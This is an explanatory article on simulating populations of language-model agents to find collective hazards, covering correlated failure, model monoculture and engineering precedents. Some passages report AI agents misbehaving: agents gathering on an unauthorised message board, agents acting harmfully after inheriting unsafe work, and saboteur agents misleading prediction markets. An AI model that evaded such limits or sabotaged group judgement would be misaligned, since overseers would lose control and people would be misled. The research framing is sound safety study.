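# Population size, model mix and monoculture in simulations of AI agent hazards

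## Simulating populations of AI agents to find hazards

An agent-based simulation is a computer experiment in which many separate decision-makers interact in an artificial environment while a researcher records what the group does. Economists, ecologists and sociologists have run such simulations for decades. Since about 2023, researchers have also used language models, the systems behind chatbots, as the decision-makers. Some of them do this for safety, to find out what could go wrong when large numbers of AI agents interact before it happens in a real market or social network.

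A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To make it act, engineers wrap it in ordinary program code, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the *harness*. The harness writes the prompts, runs the tools the model selects, keeps track of what has happened and calls the model again, with no person steering each step. The trained language model inside is the *base model*. An *agent* is a base model together with the instructions, memory and tools that let it act over many steps. Two agents can therefore run on the same base model but have different jobs and memories.

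Agents in older simulations followed rules written by a programmer instead of using a language model. In the classic example, Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of housing, households with only a mild preference about their neighbours sort themselves into strongly segregated districts, even though no rule calls for segregation. Ecologists use the method too. *Integrating models of human behaviour between the individual and population levels*, a paper on conservation, cautions that small changes to the starting conditions or the rules can have large effects later, so these models are often better at showing which mechanisms could produce a pattern than at predicting real behaviour.

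Language models replace the written rules that agents followed in older simulations. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSociety*, point out that earlier simulations of public opinion usually represented a person's view as a number and persuasion as an equation, whereas people argue in sentences. Agents built on language models also argue in sentences, and they can do things the designer never thought of. But nobody can learn these agents' rules by reading the program. Checking a simulation against reality was already the hard part of the older method, and Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, expect the opacity of language models to make it harder.

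### One round, step by step

In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) built a simulated social network whose forty users are all AI agents. The simulation runs for 100 steps. Before the first step, every agent publishes one post so that no agent starts on an empty site. In each step, the program activates about 30 per cent of the agents at random, or roughly twelve.

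The program first gives each of the twelve agents a prompt containing a recap of the agent's recent activity and the replies it has received, a one-line reminder of its character, and a feed of posts from earlier steps. Recent and much-discussed posts rank higher in the feed, with some random noise so that the agents do not all see the same list. The base model then reads the prompt and calls one of three tools, which let it open a post with its comment thread, write a comment or publish a post of its own. The turn ends when the agent comments or posts, or after six tool calls if it has done neither. The program adds the new posts and comments and recalculates the ranking only when the next step begins, so agents that wake in the same step cannot react to one another.

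Over 100 steps this comes to about 1,200 turns, or 30 for each agent. The handover between steps is what matters for safety, since one agent's output becomes another's input. A mistaken claim in step 3 can appear at the top of a dozen feeds in step 4.

### What a simulation can find that a list or a single test cannot

A *hazard* here is a pattern of behaviour in the population that could cause serious harm, even if no single agent is at fault. Researchers have compiled lists of such patterns, such as collusion, conflict and failure to coordinate. Pierucci and colleagues, who wrote one of these lists, acknowledge that a list can include herding without showing which rules of interaction are enough to produce it, whether it needs a minimum number of agents, or whether a small change to the rules would stop it.

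In their own experiment, the researchers had agents browse a feed of 48 news items, reshuffled each time, and endorse the ones they chose. They varied whether agents could see how many endorsements an item already had. Position in the feed affected the agents' choices far more than popularity did, though one would expect the opposite. Agents chose almost exclusively from the first few slots, and a strong show of endorsements did not help an item lower down. Anyone who controls the ranking could therefore steer the whole population's attention without writing anything persuasive.

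Herding was on the list of hazards before that experiment began, so the simulation found an unexpected cause of a known hazard. Looking for unlisted hazards requires a looser design, in which agents have many possible actions and no fixed task, and researchers log everything and search the log afterwards. Even then, the environment limits which hazards can appear. For example, agents that cannot pay one another will never commit payment fraud, however long the simulation runs.

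Testing one agent thoroughly can miss hazards that appear only when agents interact. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) compares how agents behave alone and in a group. The agents monitor computer security and must either escalate an alert to a human or dismiss it. Two of the alerts differ only in whether one minor record is missing or has arrived. When an agent judged alone, its probability of dismissing them differed by only 0.043. The experiment then put twelve such agents, all on one base model and none of them a saboteur, into random pairs over fifteen rounds, with each agent remembering its last five encounters. The gap grew to 0.28 and reversed direction, so the group dismissed more often the alert that a lone agent was slightly less likely to dismiss.

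The experiment's prompt encouraged agreement by telling agents that matching their partner earned a reward. The experiment also concerned a borderline judgement. Where the evidence was clear, the group ended up close to what a lone agent already preferred, so a single-agent test is informative for easy cases but misleading for close ones, because it cannot show how far the judgement will shift once other agents are involved. *WolfSociety* (2026), a study of harmful agents in a simulated financial society, starts from the same premise that the safety of a group does not follow from tests of its members.

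*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling the agents in the configuration in which they will be deployed and letting them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment. A set of questions and answers is too short for failures of this kind to build up and spread.

### The designer's choices

Anyone who builds such a simulation has to choose several settings before running it, and each can change the results. One is *population size*, written N, which is forty in the social network above. Another is *composition*, meaning which base models, personas, tools and information the agents have, and in what proportions.

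Roytburg and Ippolito divided their forty agents into four groups of ten and ran each group on a different base model. Each agent's prompt assigns it a *persona*, which is a role, biography or character. The personas come from real accounts on Moltbook, a social platform whose users are AI agents, and each consists of a display name, a short biography and up to five old posts. One persona is an analyst of the "agent economy" with a passion for visibility strategies. The prompt does not include the name of the agent's base model.

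An agent's tools determine what it can do. The forty agents have three tools each, while *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent more than 120. Some of those work only in certain places, so an agent must walk to the town hall to vote. The information agents receive can also change the results. In the security experiment, the gap between the two alerts almost disappeared once agents could read one another's one-sentence reasons as well as their decisions.

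The designer also decides who interacts with whom. On the social network, any agent may answer any other, and the feed selects which agents interact. Magistrali and Shani paired agents at random. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), each agent sees the current opinion of every other agent before giving its own. The number of rounds matters because some failures take time to develop.

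A *run* is one complete simulation. A *seed* is the number that fixes its random choices, such as which twelve agents wake in step 1 and how the noise reorders their feeds. Roytburg and Ippolito ran the forty-agent network 24 times, using two seeds and twelve ways of assigning models to personas for each seed.

De Marzo and colleagues show why one run is not enough. They had fifty agents on one base model choose repeatedly between two political positions, with 25 runs from each of seven starting points. From an even split, the group consistently moved to the first position. When 15 agents started on the first position and 35 on the second, some runs ended in near-unanimity for one side and some for the other. A researcher who did only one run from that start would have reported just one of these opposite outcomes.

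Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, say that most published findings in this field come from a single run. They ran a world of fifty agents ten times from identical starting conditions. Of 37 measures of the whole world, 32 stayed stable from run to run. The other five varied, including how strongly agents preferred contacts from their own region.

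A designer who changes two simulation settings at once cannot tell which one changed the result. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers fifteen risk scenarios. It keeps the agents' roles, prompts and goals fixed and changes only features of the interaction, such as the communication network or the incentives. It repeats each condition over several trials.

### From ten agents to a million

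Published simulations differ in size by a factor of 100,000. The largest here is a run on OASIS, a social media simulator that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*OASIS*, 2024) built to hold up to a million agents. The simulator follows the same cycle as the forty-agent network, with a recommendation system that chooses what each agent sees and a clock that activates agents according to their hourly habits. AgentSociety, Piao and colleagues' platform, simulates a city in which agents travel, work, spend money and send messages. Its main experiments involve just over 10,000 agents. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (*A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents*, 2025) later ran it with 30,000 in an engineering test.

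| Simulation | Agents | Base models | Personas | What agents can do | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence World, by Akkil and colleagues | 10 per world | Four worlds on one model each; a fifth mixes all four | Roles such as scientist or conflict mediator | More than 120 tools | 15 days, several runs per world |
| Social network, by Roytburg and Ippolito | 40 | Four, with ten agents each | Accounts from Moltbook | Read, comment, post | 100 steps, 24 runs |
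| Repeated world, by Alisch and colleagues | 50 | One in the main experiment | Fixed character descriptions from a public dataset | Public posts, private messages, group workspaces | 700 simulated hours over ten runs |
| AgentSociety, by Piao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues | Over 10,000; 30,000 in the engineering test | One in the engineering test | Profiles with age, education, personality | Travel, work, spend, send messages | About 5 million interactions in the main simulation |
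| OASIS, by Yang and colleagues | 1 million in the largest run | One | Mostly generated profiles with age, personality, profession | 21 types of action across the platform | 60 steps in the largest run |

The number of agents in a simulation is a poor guide to how much each one does. In the million-agent run on OASIS, an ordinary agent had a 1 per cent chance of taking a turn in each of the 60 steps. That averages 0.6 turns per agent, and if the draws were independent, more than half of the million never acted. Each of the forty agents on the small network took about thirty turns.

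The amount of text an agent reads varies just as widely. In the 30,000-agent test of AgentSociety, calls to the base model averaged 348 tokens (word fragments), or about 260 words. Alisch and colleagues allowed each of their fifty agents up to 65,536 tokens. Every turn requires at least one model call, so designers trade the number of agents against how much each can process. Hazards that depend on long memory or clever tool use are therefore more likely to turn up in the simulations near the top of the table, and hazards that depend on large numbers of agents in those near the bottom.

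### One model for everyone

Roytburg and Ippolito observe that most studies of agent behaviour run every agent on the same base model. With the model held constant, any difference in behaviour between two groups of agents must come from something else, such as the persona or the rules, which is usually what the researcher wants to study. A single model is also simpler to operate. Alisch and colleagues served all fifty agents from four copies of one model. When they tried other models in the same harness, one used every part of it while another barely engaged with the world. A designer who mixes models has to handle such differences within a single run.

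Researchers concerned that their results depend on the choice of model typically repeat the experiment with the whole population switched to another model. Roytburg and Ippolito object that this treats the model as a confounder to rule out, when agents on different models will interact in real networks. In their network, an agent's base model explained more of the attention its posts received than its persona did.

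A *model monoculture* is a population in which all or nearly all agents run on the same base model, and a *mixed-model population* is one whose agents run on two or more. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where it means a large area planted with a single crop, so a disease that can kill one plant can kill them all. Computer security researchers adopted the word for networks of machines that run identical software and so share every vulnerability. Clifford Stoll warned of this risk in 1989, after the Morris worm had spread across the early internet. The worm could attack only certain systems and infected a couple of thousand machines. Stoll wrote that it would have disabled about fifty thousand if every machine on the network had run the same version of Unix. Dan Geer, a security specialist, later made the same argument about the dominance of Microsoft Windows.

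In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan applied the word to automated decisions, using "algorithmic monoculture" to describe employers who rank job applicants with the same algorithm. They proved that, under certain conditions, each employer does better by adopting the shared algorithm, but the employers' hires get worse overall. This can happen even when the algorithm is more accurate than the human judges it replaces.

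The farming comparison fits AI agents less well than it fits computers. Two computers with the same operating system have the same security flaws, but a flaw that causes one agent to fail may not affect another with the same base model. The agents read different prompts and carry different memories, and the model usually picks its words partly at random.

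## Correlated failure and the effective number of agents

How often agents on one base model fail together is a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it. Two agents' failures are *correlated* when the cases that defeat one also tend to defeat the other. The *error correlation*, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), runs from 0 for unrelated failures to 1 for agents that always fail on the same cases. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a paper on systems in which many agents vote, gives the formula for agents that each fail on a fraction p of cases:

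ρ = [P(both fail) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

Two agents whose failures are independent still both fail on p² of cases. The numerator is the rate of joint failure in excess of p², and the denominator is the largest possible excess. For example, two agents that each fail on 10 per cent of cases would both fail on 1 per cent if their failures were independent. At ρ = 0.7 they both fail on 7.3 per cent, so when one fails there is a 73 per cent chance that the other does too.

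### Common causes and contagion

In a *common-cause failure*, several agents fail together because they share a defect or an input, without influencing one another. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an example from live trading. Separate calls to language models for trading signals erred in the same direction, predicting price rises that did not happen.

*Contagion* is failure that passes from one agent to another through their interaction. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single error in teams of cooperating agents, and it spread from message to message until failure was widespread.

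An observer who sees only the outcome may be unable to tell whether agents communicated or arrived at the same behaviour separately. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, discuss an incident in which OpenAI agents working on separate tasks gathered on an unauthorised message board, with roughly 1,200 participants. The gathering alone doesn't show whether the agents passed the board's location to one another through an unnoticed channel, found it in shared task inputs or on the public web, or discovered it independently.

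Researchers can separate correlation due to a common cause from correlation due to interaction by running the same agents again without interaction. They keep the base model, prompts, tools and cases, cut every channel between agents, and measure ρ again. Any correlation that remains must come from a common cause, and any change between the two runs is the effect of interaction. Magistrali and Shani made this kind of comparison in their security experiment, where most of the gap between the two alerts appeared only once the agents interacted.

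The agents must actually be isolated, however. Wu and colleagues found that a widely available test harness put its agents in separate software containers that could still exchange data by default. Agents can also share a weakness that appears only when a message triggers it. In the same study, agents took harmful actions on 0 to 5 per cent of normal tasks, but on 40 to 95 per cent after inheriting a record of unsafe work in progress. Isolated runs on normal tasks would have shown almost no common weakness. A researcher can test for one by giving every isolated agent the same message and counting how many act on it.

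In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They inserted a factual error either into the task input that the agents shared or into the input of one agent. Across six ways of organising a team and three base models, the shared error lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, and the single-agent error lowered it by about 2 to 4. In one team the shared error cut accuracy from 38 to 8 per cent. The shared error reached more agents from the start, so the comparison is not between equal amounts of error, but it suggests that teams can absorb one member's mistake far better than a mistake they all begin with.

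How far contagion spreads depends on how the agents are connected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises tests in which messages between agents were corrupted. Flat teams still completed 53 per cent of their tasks, compared with about 3 per cent for chains and hierarchies, because the correct evidence could travel by another path. Extra paths do not protect against a common cause, because the same error arrives along all of them.

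### What an average of correlated agents is worth

Suppose N agents estimate the same quantity, such as tomorrow's price of a share. Each agent's error averages zero over many cases and has variance σ², which is the average of the squared error. The errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, so their covariance is ρσ².

The error of the group's average is the sum of the N errors divided by N. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are N variances and N(N − 1) ordered pairs, and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N²:

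Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

Adding agents shrinks the first term in the bracket towards zero but leaves the second term, ρ, untouched. For independent agents ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/N. The *effective number of agents*, N_eff, is the number of independent agents whose average would have the same variance as that of the correlated group. Setting σ²/N_eff equal to the expression above gives

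N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

As N grows, the effective number of agents rises toward its upper limit, 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.7, ten agents are equivalent to 10/7.3, or 1.37, independent ones. A thousand agents are equivalent to 1,000/700.3, or 1.43, which equals the limit to two decimal places. The extra 990 agents add about 0.06 of an independent agent.

The formula comes from survey statistics. People on the same street tend to give similar answers, so a hundred interviews on one street provide less information than a hundred across a country. Leslie Kish's *Survey Sampling* (1965) is the usual reference for the denominator, which statisticians call the *design effect*. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated it for five models that voted on whether software packages involve cryptography. The number of yes votes per package varied 3.1 times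 as much as it would have if the votes were independent, so the five votes were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. But this method also counts agreement on correct answers, while ρ as defined above counts only shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the formula closely fit the results from a panel of nine different models, which was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes.

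If some pairs of agents are more alike than others, the formula still holds with the average correlation in place of ρ, as long as the agents have equal variances. The assumption that errors average zero matters more, because averaging doesn't reduce a bias that every agent shares, like the optimism of the trading signals, however many agents there are. Agents with a shared bias can still differ widely from one another, as those on one base model did in the asset markets of *Machine Spirits* (2026).

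### Ten failures at once

An average failure rate does not measure correlation. Ten agents that each fail on 10 per cent of cases produce an average of one failure per case, whether or not their failures are correlated. The table compares three such groups.

| Ten agents, each failing on 10% of cases | Independent | ρ = 0.7 | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per case | 1 | 1 | 1 |
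| Chance that no agent fails | 35% | 81% | 90% |
| Chance that six or more fail | 0.015% | 8.9% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10 billion | 3.8% | 10% |

The outer columns are simple arithmetic: 0.1 multiplied by itself ten times is one in 10 billion, and agents that always fail together all fail whenever one does. The middle column uses the *beta-binomial model*. In this model each case has its own difficulty, a probability of failure drawn from a curve known as the beta distribution, and the agents then fail independently with that probability. At ρ = 0.7 most cases are easy for every agent and a few are hard for every agent. When k agents have failed on a case, the chance that the next one fails too is

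[p(1 − ρ) + kρ] / [1 − ρ + kρ]

This is 10 per cent for the first agent, 73 per cent for the second, 84 per cent for the third and 96 per cent for the tenth. Multiplying all ten gives 3.8 per cent.

Another model with the same p and ρ gives a different result. *The Six Sigma Agent* assumes that all agents succeed or fail together with probability ρ, and otherwise act independently. The chance that all ten fail is then 0.7 × 0.1, or 7 per cent. Pairwise correlation therefore does not determine how often all agents fail at once, so a researcher who cares about that event has to count it directly.

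The same paper overstates how much correlation a group can tolerate. It gives about 0.99 as the highest correlation at which eleven agents that each err 5 per cent of the time can reach "six sigma" reliability, an industrial standard of 3.4 failures per million. By the paper's own formula, a group with that correlation fails on nearly 5 per cent of cases, and reaching the standard would require a correlation below 0.0001.

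N_eff measures how reliable an average is, but it is of little use for judging how well a simulation can discover rare hazards, for which one agent doing something unexpected may be enough. In the beta-binomial example, going from ten agents to a thousand raises N_eff only from 1.37 to 1.43, but it raises the chance that at least one agent fails on a given case from 19 to 33 per cent. Correlation still makes failures harder to discover, since ten independent agents would produce at least one failure on 65 per cent of cases.

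### A prediction market with one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of these quantities in a single-model population. In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if a particular answer is right, so a share's price indicates how likely the traders think that answer is. The market works because individual mistakes cancel out, which requires them to be at least partly independent.

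The researchers ran ten traders on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and each had one correct and one wrong answer. The agents traded in random order over three rounds. On its turn, an agent saw the current prices, named an answer and stated its confidence. If its confidence exceeded that answer's price, the agent spent a fraction of its money equal to the gap, up to 95 per cent. Agents started with $100 and carried their wealth through 50 questions, so accurate agents gained influence. An automated market maker set the price of answer i at exp(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b), where qᵢ is the number of shares sold in answer i and b, set to 100, controls how far a purchase moves the price.

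The researchers marked each agent's 50 answers right or wrong and correlated the records of every pair. The average correlation (ρ) among honest agents was 0.696, which makes ten agents equivalent to 1.38 independent ones. This correlation includes data from markets that also contained saboteurs. In markets with only honest agents, ρ was between 0.60 and 0.68. The agents were all right or all wrong on far more questions than they would have been if their errors were independent.

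| Agents in the market | Market accuracy | ρ | N_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no market) | 70.2% | – | 1 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 0.635 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 0.655 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 0.684 | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 0.668 | 1.48 |

The last column is the formula applied to the measured ρ, so it does not confirm the theory, although Begin and colleagues present it as doing so. The accuracy column is the independent evidence. Using eight times as many agents made no detectable difference to accuracy, and no market did better than a single agent. For comparison, a majority vote of ten independent agents, each right 70 per cent of the time, would be right about 90 per cent of the time.

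The paper also includes the data needed for the test without interaction. When the researchers ran Llama agents separately, with no market, ρ was 0.59. That is close to the range for the all-honest markets, so the correlation in those markets came almost entirely from a common cause, even though the agents could see the effect of earlier trades in the price.

To find that cause, Begin and colleagues compared *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during training, from just before and just after preference optimization. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then to favour answers that people or other models preferred over rejected alternatives (preference optimization).

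| Model | ρ before | ρ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The correlation rose after preference optimization in every comparison. Princeton's model shows the largest increase, but its accuracy beforehand was barely above chance, and agents that guess make unrelated errors. The two Tulu models, from the Allen Institute for AI, are a better guide, with increases of 0.24 and 0.28. Begin and colleagues attribute the rise to preference optimization concentrating probability on a few favoured answers, so that ten agents drawing from the same model mostly draw the same answer. A Llama model with no fine-tuning still had a ρ of 0.36, so some of the correlation was already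 present after pretraining.

The larger Tulu model was also ten points more accurate at the later checkpoint, so a developer would reasonably choose that checkpoint for a single agent. But ten agents running it are equivalent to only 1.3 independent agents, compared with 1.9 at the earlier checkpoint, so using ten agents adds less to what one can already do.

The researchers also varied *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced ρ from 0.85 to 0.54 and lowered accuracy by about two points, but ten agents were still equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones. At a temperature of 1.5, ρ dropped to 0.21, while accuracy fell to 61.9 per cent. Random word choice makes agents differ when the model gives several answers similar probability, but if it strongly favours a wrong answer, most agents will still repeat it.

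In a further comparison, some agents had instructions to work out the truth and then promote the opposite answer. With one such saboteur among ten agents, accuracy was 74.0 per cent in a debate where agents read one another's arguments and 67.6 per cent in the market. With nine saboteurs, accuracy fell to 44.0 per cent in the debate but only to 59.6 per cent in the market. Arguments help when most of them are honest, but they also spread wrong answers more easily than a price does.

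The experiment's numbers may not apply to other settings, for several reasons. Each question had only two possible answers, so any two agents that were wrong gave the same wrong answer, whereas on open questions their wrong answers could differ. Questions about popular misconceptions may raise ρ because the misconceptions appear in the training text. The agents were almost always 90 to 100 per cent confident and followed a fixed betting rule, unlike a trader who adapts. The models had at most 70 billion parameters and are much less capable than those in use in late 2026. Even among small models, ρ for agents on the same model ranged from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral 7B, and mixing models or assigning different roles lowered it. A simulation of other agents therefore needs its own measurement of ρ instead of the 0.7 found in this experiment.

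### Precedents in engineering

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem with pumps and generators. If a plant has three pumps, any one of which is enough, and each fails to start 1 per cent of the time, independence implies that all three fail once in a million attempts. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes several corrections. The simplest is the *beta-factor model*, which has nothing to do with the beta distribution. It splits the failure probability Q of each pump into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a part βQ that strikes every pump at once. The probability that all three fail is then about

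[(1 − β)Q]³ + βQ

When β is 10 per cent, this probability is one in a thousand, which is a thousand times higher than it would be if the pumps failed independently. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so adding a fourth pump would barely reduce it.

The beta-factor model assumes that either one component fails or all of them do. The *alpha-factor model*, which the NRC uses in its own plant models, also covers partial failures by estimating from past events how often exactly one, two or three components fail together. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe common-cause failures as important contributors to risk at commercial nuclear plants in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. Analysts look for what components share, such as design, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The shared part can be as small as the packing that seals a pump.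 In 1998, packing failures at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee caused a common-cause failure of pumps driven by electric motors and pumps driven by steam turbines.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies the beta-factor model to language models. Three agents read chemical hazard statements from web pages, and a program kept the statements that a majority reported. If all of the best agent's failures have a shared cause, the vote cannot be more reliable than that agent alone. Adding copies of the last agent in a chain also cannot correct an error that an earlier stage passes to all of them. The program that counts the votes is another common cause of failure. If it failed 5 per cent of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the second-best agent.

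In the 1970s, software engineers proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program independently, all versions run side by side, and the majority output is used. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes new interest in the method because language models have made extra versions cheap. The very high reliability expected from it depends on the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently.

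In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the universities of Virginia and California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 test cases and was then run on a million random inputs, with a separate, heavily tested program supplying the correct answers.

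Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, when about 126 such cases would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved versions from both universities. Their students were 3,000 miles apart, so contagion is an unlikely explanation. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. Others forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, which is also the idea behind the beta-binomial model.

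Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent the method, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph objected that the programs were small classroom exercises, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles, where developers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

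In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the Los Angeles study had counted identical faults and never tested whether failures coincided. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and many in their experiment had done so. They added that the Los Angeles specification prescribed so much of the design that the versions had little room to differ. Their strongest evidence was a replication by a NASA group that was led by David Eckhardt and included Kelly. The group examined 20 programs from four universities in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. Better development methods might still reduce coincident failures, as the critics claimed, but the critics had no controlled experiment to support this.

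Voting has some value in both sides' data. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000 and the average team of three on 4 in 100,000, an improvement of about seventeen times. If the versions had failed independently, the team's rate would have been roughly one in a million. These figures imply a ρ of only 0.02 to 0.06 between two versions picked at random, which makes three versions equivalent to 2.7 to 2.9 independent ones. Although the versions are almost independent by that measure, a majority of them failed nearly forty times as often as a majority of independent versions would have. When failures are rare, a very small correlation is enough to account for most joint failures.

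Testing cannot rule out a small correlation between agents' failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs, which for aircraft is about one failure in a billion hours. Simulated populations have the same problem at much higher failure rates. If all agents never fail together in a thousand independent runs, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 runs, at 95 per cent confidence.

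## When a shared model steadies a population and when it destabilises it

Agents that act alike do harm when their shared action is wrong or when the task needs them to act differently. In other cases similarity helps. For example, ten traders who all notice that a share is underpriced will correct its price faster than ten who disagree. A high correlation between agents is therefore not enough to tell whether a model monoculture is dangerous, and some of the best-known results on monoculture are narrower than the comparison with farming suggests.

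### Two firms and one ranking

The warnings from farming and computer security concern rare shocks. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that monoculture can cause a loss without a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms cannot see candidates' true values, so each relies on a ranking that contains random errors. A firm can produce its own ranking or use one from an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but every firm that uses it gets the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

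Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. In the *Mallows model*, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse, the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ⁻ᵈ, where d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order and φ is the accuracy. Let φ be 2 for each firm's own ranking and 2.2 for the algorithm's. A firm's own ranking then puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the algorithm's.

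If both firms switch to the algorithm, the average value of the hire rises from 1.43 to 1.48 for the firm that hires first, but falls from 1.05 to 1.00 for the firm that hires second. The difference arises when the first firm hires the middle candidate by mistake and leaves the best one available. An independent ranking then places the best candidate above the worst 76 per cent of the time. The shared ranking, which already contains one mistake, does so only 69 per cent of the time.

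Neither firm knows in advance whether it will hire first, so the table gives a firm's average over both positions.

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it and get 1.239 each, although they would have had 1.241 with their own, less accurate rankings. The loss is only about 0.2 per cent, and it occurs only when the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3 and 60.5 per cent of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own ranking. Above it, the firms do better sharing the algorithm than using two independent rankings.

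The general proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the candidate ranked first on either list must be better on average than the one ranked second on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though their combined result would be better if each used its own ranking.

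The Mallows model always meets these conditions, but other kinds of error do not. With 15 candidates and errors drawn from a Laplace distribution, which produces large errors more often than a bell curve does, a firm can be better off using the same ranking as its rival than an equally accurate one of its own. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard way of generating imperfect rankings, sharing a ranking has no effect of its own. The size of the loss also varies, and is about 4 per cent in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples.

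*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when firms choose freely among any number of shared and private rankings, the best possible arrangement produces at most twice the total value of the one they settle on. This bound requires, roughly, that every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If there is no limit on how far rankings can violate that condition, the loss is also unbounded. The result also depends on firms being able to abandon the shared ranking when doing so benefits them. Agents in a single-model simulation have no such choice, because the designer chose their model.

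Raghavan has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, simulated hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates. Firms with independent estimates of each candidate hired better people than firms that shared a single estimate of the same accuracy, but firms that shared the average of all the independent estimates did best. The ordinary shared algorithm did worse because it used less information. Hedden and Raghavan concede that pooling everyone's information may be too expensive in practice, and that if a shared algorithm always picks the candidates who look best, firms may never discover the ones it has underrated.

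### Traders with true and false information

In a market for a single share, all traders can help to move one price to the right level, so agreement has an obvious use. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each trader's order into two parts to study when agreement helps. If G is the gap between the share's true value and its last price, the order of agent i is

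aᵢ = λᵢG + rᵢ

The *corrective part*, λᵢG, pushes the price towards the true value. Its coefficient λᵢ is the slope of a straight line fitted to the agent's orders against the gap, so it measures how strongly the agent trades when the price is wrong. The *residual*, rᵢ, is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or a shortage of cash. If residuals have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average cannot fall below ρσ² however many agents there are, just as with correlated errors. Ross and colleagues call this limit the *risk floor*. Unlike an error, a residual need not be a mistake, since it can be a sensible response to an analyst's report.

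Ross and colleagues then divide the residual by source:

rᵢ = model-family part + shared-environment part + individual part

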